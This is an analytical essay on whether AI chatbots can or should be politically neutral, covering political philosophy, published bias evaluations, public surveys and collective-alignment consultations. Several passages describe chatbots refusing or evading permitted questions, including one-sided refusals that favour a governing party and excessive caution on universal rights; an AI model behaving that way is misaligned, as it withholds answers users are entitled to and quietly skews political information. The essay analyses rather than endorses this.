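Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, a paper about conflicting goals in AI, explain that Rawls gave up neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life over others, and trying to counteract this is futile. A country that teaches all children their legal rights will make it harder for a strict sect to keep its young people, even if no official means the sect harm. Rawls thought a just society might have to accept this with regret. He kept a limited neutrality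 of aim, which protects only ways of life that respect other people's rights. He didn't claim that his theory was neutral in procedure, since it starts from the idea that citizens are free and equal.

Evidence that a chatbot has changed people's opinions doesn't by itself show that its developer did anything wrong. But a chatbot's effects are useful evidence about its developer's aims. If a developer learns that her chatbot moves voters towards one party in every test and she leaves it alone, her claim to good intentions will soon stop being credible.

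Joseph Raz also thought complete neutrality was impossible, particularly towards ideals that people have not yet adopted. But he added that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" (quoted in Dai and Xiao). A radio station that gives one party 55 percent of its election coverage is closer to neutral than one that gives it 90 percent. So even if no chatbot can be perfectly neutral, that doesn't excuse one that is badly slanted.

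### Two reasons not to want neutrality

Raz didn't think the state had to be neutral. He was a perfectionist, which in political philosophy means someone who believes governments may promote good ways of living. He valued people's freedom to choose their own lives, but thought it was worth little if all the options were bad. By this reasoning, a government may pay for orchestras and national parks, and it could also pay for a chatbot that encourages lonely users to join a choir.

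The usual objection to perfectionism is that citizens who reject the state's idea of a good life still have to pay for it. Perfectionism also supports mandates less than it may seem to. Raz wanted governments to rely mainly on encouragement, because coercion takes away the freedom that makes a good choice valuable. His reasoning is a much better argument for a public chatbot that people can ignore than for a rule that binds every chatbot. And because perfectionism is about ways of life, such as whether the state should promote choirs, it gives the state no reason to promote the ruling party.

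The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to neutrality because she thinks reason can't resolve the deepest conflicts over values, and every consensus leaves somebody out. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that democracy should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard for their views but accept each other's right to hold them. She complains that when Rawls limits his theory to "reasonable" views, he makes a political decision to exclude some views but presents it as a requirement of reason, which makes it harder for the people who hold those views to object.

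A balanced answer can also hide other views. If a chatbot sets out two respectable views on immigration, a user may never learn that a third exists. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people's judgements fall into several groups with incompatible values. Mouffe's argument suggests that a country would do better with several chatbots that openly disagree than with one designed to please everybody.

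That works only if people listen to more than one of them. Mouffe also sets a limit, since the adversaries in her account must share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they disagree about what those mean. She admits that this limit is political, which makes it easier to contest, but somebody still has to set it.

### The claim that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues, for several reasons, that no AI system can be fully neutral. It defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

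One argument that an AI system can't be neutral is that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. This shows only that a developer can't reach neutrality by averaging opinions. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal and the chatbot recommends a limit of 15 weeks, it has taken a position, and people who want no limit will disagree with it as much as people who want a ban. But the chatbot can instead report what each side wants and why, without recommending anything, which doesn't require a midpoint between them.

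A chatbot that answers a question about abortion by presenting both sides still makes assumptions. It treats abortion as an open question, which a user who believes abortion is murder may find as offensive as most people would find a balanced answer about slavery. It also presents only the views that someone chose to include, and that choice can't be neutral in the way the chatbot can be neutral between those views.

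Fisher and colleagues also argue that taking no action favours the stronger side. A chatbot that won't say who should win an election leaves the governing party with whatever advantages it already has. Its silence therefore isn't neutral in effect, but Rawls had given up on that kind of neutrality. The chatbot may still be neutral in aim if it would be just as silent with the opposition in power.

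They also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, since effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But being hard to verify doesn't make neutrality impossible, and a model is easier to check than a government minister. A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times with the names of the parties swapped. The answers will show whether the model treats the parties alike, though not what the developer intended.

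One technical argument against neutrality is that training data and human raters are biased. This is a good reason to expect slanted models today, but it doesn't prove that all future models must be slanted. Another is that a model's answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer. But slanted answers aren't evidence of favouritism if they vary randomly in both directions.

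The hardest argument to answer is that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who thinks heretics should be silenced will not regard any tolerant chatbot as neutral. Fisher and colleagues concede that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it depends on such values.

### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is unattainable, so they propose eight approximations. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control. Some approximations apply to a single answer, others to a whole system or to all the systems on the market. In the table, M(x) is a system's answer to the input x, y\* is a direct answer, and k is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

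| Level | Technique | Formal definition | What users get | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | No answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Answer | Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y\*}) > k | A related reply that doesn't answer the question | Clarity, user control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | All m reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A slanted answer with a description of its slant | Safety, fairness |
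| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Similar answers whoever asks and whichever party is involved | User control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | User Uⱼ gets model Mⱼ | A model that shares the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Mᵢ with B(i) | A slanted model with a published description of its bias | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Many models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

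Avoidance, the least familiar of these, is formally defined to require only that a reply's meaning be far enough from a direct answer. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, an avoidant model might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. An unrelated remark about the weather would also meet the definition. A relevant fact can still suggest a view. For example, if the model mentions that schools currently get 30 percent, the user may take this as approval of the figure.

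Reasonable pluralism gives users much more, but its definition assumes that somebody has already decided which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues borrow the idea from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. They also warn that long lists of views may overwhelm users and that equal space can make a weak view look credible.

Uniform neutrality requires a model to express similar sentiments about, for example, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A model that insulted both men equally would meet this requirement, and Fisher and colleagues accept that a uniform system can still give biased answers. Reflective neutrality is harder to recognise as neutrality because the model adopts each user's politics, whether conservative or socialist. This respects users' wishes but may keep them from hearing other views.

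The definition of neutrality through diversity has a more serious flaw, because variance measures how far apart the models are, not whether they balance. Suppose testers score models from −1 for far left to +1 for far right. In a lopsided market, nine models score −1 and one scores +1, so the mean is −0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. In a balanced market, five models score −0.5 and five score +0.5, so the variance is 0.25. If neutrality requires a variance of at least 0.3, only the lopsided market counts as neutral.

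### When cautious answers add up to bias

A model can also be slanted overall even when each of its answers looks neutral. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 percent of questions critical of the governing party and 5 percent of questions critical of the opposition. If every refusal is the same polite sentence about staying out of politics, a user who receives one will think the chatbot is being cautious.

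Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 critical questions about the governing party and 1,000 about the opposition. It answers 600 of the questions about the governing party and 950 of those about the opposition, so it answers critical questions about the opposition more than one and a half times as often. Overall, it refuses 450 of the 2,000 questions, or 22.5 percent. A chatbot that refused 22.5 percent of the questions about each party would have the same overall rate without any slant, so the overall rate alone can't show whether a chatbot favors one party.

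If an AI system refuses 40 percent of critical questions about the governing party but only 5 percent of those about another party, a single user would struggle to notice the difference. If she asks three critical questions about the governing party, she has about a 22 percent chance of getting answers to all of them (0.6³ = 0.216). A tester who asks 100 questions about each party should get about 40 refusals for one and 5 for the other, a gap far too large to be chance. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusals can bias a system even when each refusal is fair on its own.

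The developer could reply that the questions differ, perhaps because more of those about the governing party repeat false rumours. The tester can address this by asking matched questions, such as whether a party's leader lied about the budget, and changing only the name. If only one leader lied, a fair chatbot will give different answers, but it should be equally willing to answer both questions.

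An AI system can favor the governing party without anyone intending it. For example, a developer who fears defamation claims from ministers might train the model to be careful about officials, most of whom belong to the governing party. Equal refusal rates across parties would therefore be a better standard for such a policy than good intentions.

### What ten models did with political questions

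Fisher and colleagues tested which of the answer-level techniques models already used. Dai and Xiao say the test covered nine models and 7,314 queries, although the published results list ten models. The questions included 44 about how to vote in the United States, 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 30 harmful requests, and 150 on political opinions, which the researchers asked in 20 wordings. They repeated the opinion questions with an instruction to answer as a Republican or a Democrat. They also asked about 17 conspiracy theories, both in good faith and in bad faith.

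The researchers decided beforehand that a model should directly answer questions about voting and universal rights, refuse harmful requests, and present several views on questions of political opinion. By this standard, GPT-4o did best. It presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers on political opinion, compared with 98 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92 percent for Llama 3.3 and 69 percent for DeepSeek's R1. R1 took a side without saying so in 21 percent of its answers on political opinion.

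When asked about universal rights, Claude gave a straight answer only 8 percent of the time, presented several views in 69 percent of its answers, and avoided the question in another 17 percent. The researchers treat this as excessive caution because they had classified universal rights as a subject without several perspectives to balance. Most people would agree with them about slavery. A Chinese official might disagree about the right to receive information, and would then find Claude's answer more neutral than a straight one.

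The figures are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Nearly all the percentages for political opinions are multiples of 1/149, so each model's score seems to come from 149 answers rather than 3,000. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a sample and agreed with its labels 75 percent of the time on average, but only half the time on universal rights. Developers have also replaced most of these models. The test is more useful for showing that somebody must decide which kind of answer is right for each question before anyone can count mistakes.

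### Who defines balance

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines balance as even-handedness. A tester asks a model for the same kind of help from two opposing sides, such as a defence of Democratic and then of Republican health policy, and checks whether both answers are equally thorough and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66.

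Fortune (2025) points out that Anthropic published this evaluation as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", so the company had a reason to look balanced. Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, though it didn't put itself first. GPT-5 agreed with 92 percent of its judgements on even-handedness, while a similar exercise with human graders produced only 85 percent agreement. Models may agree because they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such an answer counts as even-handed depends on the grader's instructions, which Anthropic wrote.

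OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias against the company's own Model Spec. The test has about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as volunteering an opinion, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. The worst older model scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

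OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including nonpolitical ones such as recipes and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1 percent of the political responses.

Andrew Hall of Stanford thinks companies shouldn't grade their own models for political slant, so he, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to do it. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18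 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings, from the summer of 2025, in which Grok was rated the most left-leaning major model and only Gemini wasn't noticeably slanted. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted, so a company might not lose customers by not taking sides.

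Grok's result and the 96 percent that Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's test can both be right, even if the tests used the same version. Hall's raters judged a model's answers to questions that don't lean either way, whereas Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides when asked. Similarly, a lawyer can have strong opinions about the death penalty and still write equally good briefs for and against it.

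User ratings also have limits. They measure what Americans perceive as slanted, and a Dane might find right-wing slant in an answer about health insurance that American raters call neutral. A true statement can also sound partisan if one party repeats it often. Hall reduced this problem by choosing questions without a factual answer, but the ratings therefore can't measure how models handle disputed facts.

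Using models as judges does not avoid these limits. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left, and they recognised only 19.2 percent of far-left content and 2 percent of far-right content. A government that used such a model to enforce balance would inherit these mistakes, along with the judgement of whoever had labelled the articles neutral.

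### When a government orders neutrality

A government that orders chatbots to be neutral has to decide what they should be neutral about. Hall points out that the United States demands unbiased AI but hasn't yet explained how to define or measure bias, or how to keep the policy from becoming censorship. He wants models to present the main views when a question turns on competing values, and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was up to each person to decide, which few people would consider a good example of neutrality.

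But officials must decide which questions are settled and which are contested. Fisher and colleagues offer developers a flow chart that gives slavery as an example of a subject with little or no debate. They admit that it works poorly for the question of whether human activity causes climate change, which scientists settled long ago but politicians still dispute. If a ministry classes that question as contested, it will require chatbots to present doubts that the evidence doesn't support, and if it classes an open question as settled, it will require them to leave out serious objections. In either case, the ministry could sincerely say that it was enforcing neutrality.

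The United States tried something similar with the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The government justified it partly by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. According to Hall, many people believe that the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy, since a station that said nothing about an issue didn't have to find time for every side. The regulator repealed it in 1987, partly because Americans had many other sources of news. A company that has to prove its chatbot is balanced has the same incentive to avoid politics, because refusing to discuss it is easier than discussing it fairly.

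The government that wants to hide the protest could order chatbots to be neutral about it instead of banning the subject. A chatbot could comply by refusing every question about the square, since that would treat all accounts of the day alike, and refusal is one of the eight approximations of neutrality. Officials could also require equal space for the video of police firing and for the minister's statement that nothing happened. Either order would keep people from judging the government and would seem much more respectable than censorship.

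Narrower rules leave officials less to decide. A law could require chatbots to answer matched questions about each party in parliament at similar rates, and an independent body could publish the results. Enforcing the law would not require anyone to say which party is right. The law would still need a list of parties, though, and a government that had banned its main rival could leave that party off the list.

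A law could also require companies to disclose their models' political leanings. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's slant on several scales, with separate labels for different countries. But they worry that a ruling party could demand a label measuring how much a model supports the party's leader. Civil society groups could design the labels more independently, but they have less money and can't make companies take part.

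Hall would rather base a model's default views on the judgement of the American people than leave them to governments or chief executives. This is more democratic, but it makes the majority's sense of balance the standard. In a country where nine people in ten belong to the same church, most raters might well find the church's doctrines neutral and objections to them extreme. The other tenth would have as much reason to question the majority's right to decide as they would a government's.

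## What surveys and public consultations show

Governments that mandate values for chatbots usually describe those values as the people's own. If citizens already hold them, a mandate might seem to impose little. Surveys can test parts of the governments' claim, but the main ones ask about regulating AI in general, not about what a chatbot should value. Two American companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave.

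### Who people want to make the rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either at people's safety or at innovation, and applied either nationally or internationally. Either "government authorities" or "technology firms" would write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random so they could calculate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

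Respondents preferred governments to firms by about three percentage points, choosing a government's proposal about 51 or 52 times in 100 and a firm's about 48 or 49 times. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred firms' rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI at work, the whole sample had no clear preference between governments and firms.

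This gives a defender of mandates some support, but not much. Someone who wants the government to write the rules for police cameras may not want it to decide what a chatbot says about immigration. Respondents also had only two options for who should write the rules, so anyone who wanted a citizens' panel couldn't say so. The results also weaken the sovereignty argument, because people in five of the seven countries preferred international to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

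The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people how much they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "no trust". According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. The survey covered 25 countries, but not China or Russia.

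*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 55 percent of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. The figure was 89 percent in India and 22 percent in Greece. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party had more trust than other people. In the United States, 44 percent trusted their country and 47 percent did not, and trust was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than among Democrats (36 percent).

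The party gap suggests that many people were partly judging whoever was in office. An American Democrat might distrust her country's regulation in 2025 and trust it after the next election, though the government's right to regulate wouldn't have changed. The word "effectively" also matters, because someone can believe that the police will enforce a curfew effectively and still deny that they have any right to impose one.

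Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 percent trust the European Union to regulate AI, 37 percent trust the United States and 27 percent trust China. Kenyans were unusually trusting of all three, so the student in Nairobi may well know people who are comfortable with Chinese or American rules for AI. But people can trust a foreign regulator to control AI without wanting it to decide what a Kenyan chatbot says.

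### Chatbots and their own public

If China's mandate made chatbots express the Chinese people's values, Chinese models should answer moral questions more like Chinese people than like Americans. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of people in both countries had answered.

Respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how well 36 statements describe them, for example that children should learn to be loyal to their country. Haslett and colleagues took the other 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers run in dozens of countries. For these, respondents rate whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The human answers to these 19 questions came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357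 American people.

After adjusting for some people's tendency to rate everything highly, the researchers scored how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each person's, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese people was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. The gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, also narrowed the gap only slightly.

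Chinese models therefore don't seem to reflect the Chinese public's views on everyday morals, even though their developers are under the strictest mandate in the world. The Chinese standards help explain this, because they test for banned content, and a model's answers about divorce don't affect whether it passes.

The study provides much less evidence about politics. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about political regimes, so nobody can compare models with the public on the subject that probably matters most to the regulator. The main comparison on the survey's questions also excludes five models because they always refused to answer some of the questions.

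In the Moral Foundations results, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. People within a country differ so much that the average answers may describe few of them, which makes it hard to say what "the people's values" are.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) gives a partly different picture. It compared models with Hofstede scores, which rate national cultures on dimensions such as how readily people accept unequal power. Alibaba's Qwen was close to the Chinese scores on every dimension. DeepSeek resembled the American models on unequal power and scored highest of all the models tested on indulgence, though the two Chinese models together were still close to Chinese values. The mandate evidently leaves room for Chinese models to differ from each other, as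 Qwen and Baidu's model also do.

A model can also represent some citizens better than others. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested how well models could predict the answers of particular Chinese and American survey respondents. DeepSeek was no more accurate overall than its rivals. It was less accurate than Qwen on Chinese opinions about capitalism because it wrongly predicted the views of people with low incomes and no college degree, and other models made similar errors. Officials who used such a model to gauge public opinion would get the least accurate picture of the citizens who already have the least influence.

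A third possibility is that a model's answers represent no particular public. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 gave something like an average of opinion across countries rather than the opinion of any one country. China's public was among those whose answers differed most from other countries'.

Even a perfect match between citizens' opinions and those the state requires of the chatbot wouldn't show that the requirement is legitimate. If citizens had learned those opinions from the state's schools and newspapers, Williams would say that their agreement can't justify the state's power.

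### When honest answers are risky

Most of these comparisons assume that people tell researchers what they think. In China, surveys that ask directly about the government find overwhelming support. *Making the List* cites the 2018 World Values Survey, in which 94.6 percent of respondents said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. But people who don't trust the government have good reason not to tell a researcher.

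A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking any of them about it directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and says how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70 percent support Xi. Nobody can tell from one person's answer whether she supports him, unless she agrees with all of the statements or none.

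Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments online in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, chosen to match the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province. About 94 percent said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiments put his support at 65 to 70 percent. Agreement that China's system of government is the best for the country was more than 85 percent when people were asked directly and just over 50 percent in the list experiments. On average, direct questions exaggerated support by 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with an average of 14 points across 21 earlier studies of authoritarian governments.

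Of the people who said directly that they wouldn't protest, only 8 percent gave fear of the consequences as their reason. But in the list experiments, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

Fear also seems to have hidden who was dissatisfied. When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, support was about 20 points higher among the Han than among minorities. A government that relied on the direct answers would conclude that its minorities were especially content. This is perhaps the most important result for anyone who shares Christiano's worry about groups that always lose, because the survey error is largest for minorities, whose objections matter most to that worry.

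Other list experiments mostly agree. The anthropologist Jason Hickel's online essay *Support for government in China* collects estimates of 62 percent for trust in national leaders, 66 percent for confidence in the national government and 77 percent for support for the central government. The exception is an early experiment by Wenfang Tang, which found a gap of only 4 points. Tang's interviewers met people face to face, and critics of such surveys report that respondents sometimes count the statements on their fingers, which reveals more than they intend.

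List experiments are less precise than direct questions, and people may lose count on longer lists, which would make support look lower than it is. But respondents who worry about online surveillance may hide their views even in a list, so true support could be lower than the list estimate.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents didn't give more politically correct answers when they heard that a survey was connected to the Communist Party. Perhaps they weren't afraid, or they already assumed that the Party could see any survey, so learning about the connection didn't affect their answers.

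In Russia the gap was much smaller. Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent with a list experiment and 87 percent with a direct question. But they published this in 2017, before Russia made it a crime to discredit its army, and Russians have more reason to be careful now.

The Chinese government may still have broad support, since 65 percent of the vote would be a landslide in an election. But the experiments measured support for Xi, the government and the political system, and someone can support all three and still want a chatbot that answers her questions. The estimates also come from people who live with censorship, so they can't show what those people would think if they knew what the government had hidden.

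### Asking the public to write the rules

The public can be consulted directly about a model's values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot and trained a model on the resulting rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

The 1,002 participants roughly matched the American adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because people without that experience had struggled in a trial run. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left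 275.

They didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the organisers multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the participants and group B contains the rest. If 95 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B support a statement, it has 82 percent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. If 75 percent of each group supports a statement, it is less popular overall but scores 0.56. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent support in both groups. This protects a minority, since a large majority can't pass a rule that the smaller group rejects.

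The method protects minorities partly by leaving out the subjects on which people disagree. Nearly everyone can accept that a chatbot should be honest, so that principle is kept, but a rule about whose needs should come first probably won't be. The result may be the thin agreement that worried Steingrüber and Baum. Participants also didn't decide what should happen when two of their principles conflict, which the organisers left to the model.

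The organisers then trained two models in the same way, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped. The public's set put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible, including to people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

The model trained on the public's principles and the model trained on Anthropic's principles did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but the two models did not measurably differ in which American political groups they resembled more. The public's model was also more willing to state facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing happened, while the other model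 declined to answer.

Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples rather than write principles (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Around a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec.

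People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. That is less impressive if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, because a model that ranked them at random would have scored 50 percent. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it read the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. State mandates try to control some of these subjects.

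Researchers and a second model turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidelines on political content but didn't adopt participants' wishes for tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI says it had to consider risks that participants judging one answer at a time couldn't see, such as mass political manipulation. The concern is reasonable, but acting on it left the company with the final decision on the most contested subjects. OpenAI also admits that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

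Governments have also consulted the public about AI rules, but in less structured ways. When China and Russia invited comments on their drafts, the people who responded didn't represent the population, and officials decided what to do with the comments. The public can't tell whether China's final text became milder because of ordinary citizens or because of the companies that had to comply.

### Why a thousand people can't authorise a mandate

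A random sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate the opinion of a whole country to within about three percentage points. It doesn't follow that the thousand can decide for everyone else. Other Americans didn't choose Anthropic's participants to represent them, and most never heard of the consultation.

The main obstacle is the participants' lack of power, more than the size of the group. Twelve jurors can decide whether someone is convicted because the law gave juries that power before the trial began and the judge can't ignore an acquittal. Participants in the two companies' consultations had no comparable power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* accurately lists collective alignment among its "public feedback mechanisms", since a company can listen to feedback and then do something else.

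A parliament could give a consultation more authority by promising in advance to adopt its result or hold a public vote on it. Participants would then share in the decision, and everyone else could hold the parliament responsible for giving participants that power. For example, the parliament with the equality law could ask a citizens' panel what a chatbot should say about quotas and write the answer into the statute.

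The same procedure would give much less legitimacy to the government that wants to hide the protest. Citizens who had never heard of the protest wouldn't think to propose a rule about it, and those who had been in the square would have to consider who might read their votes.
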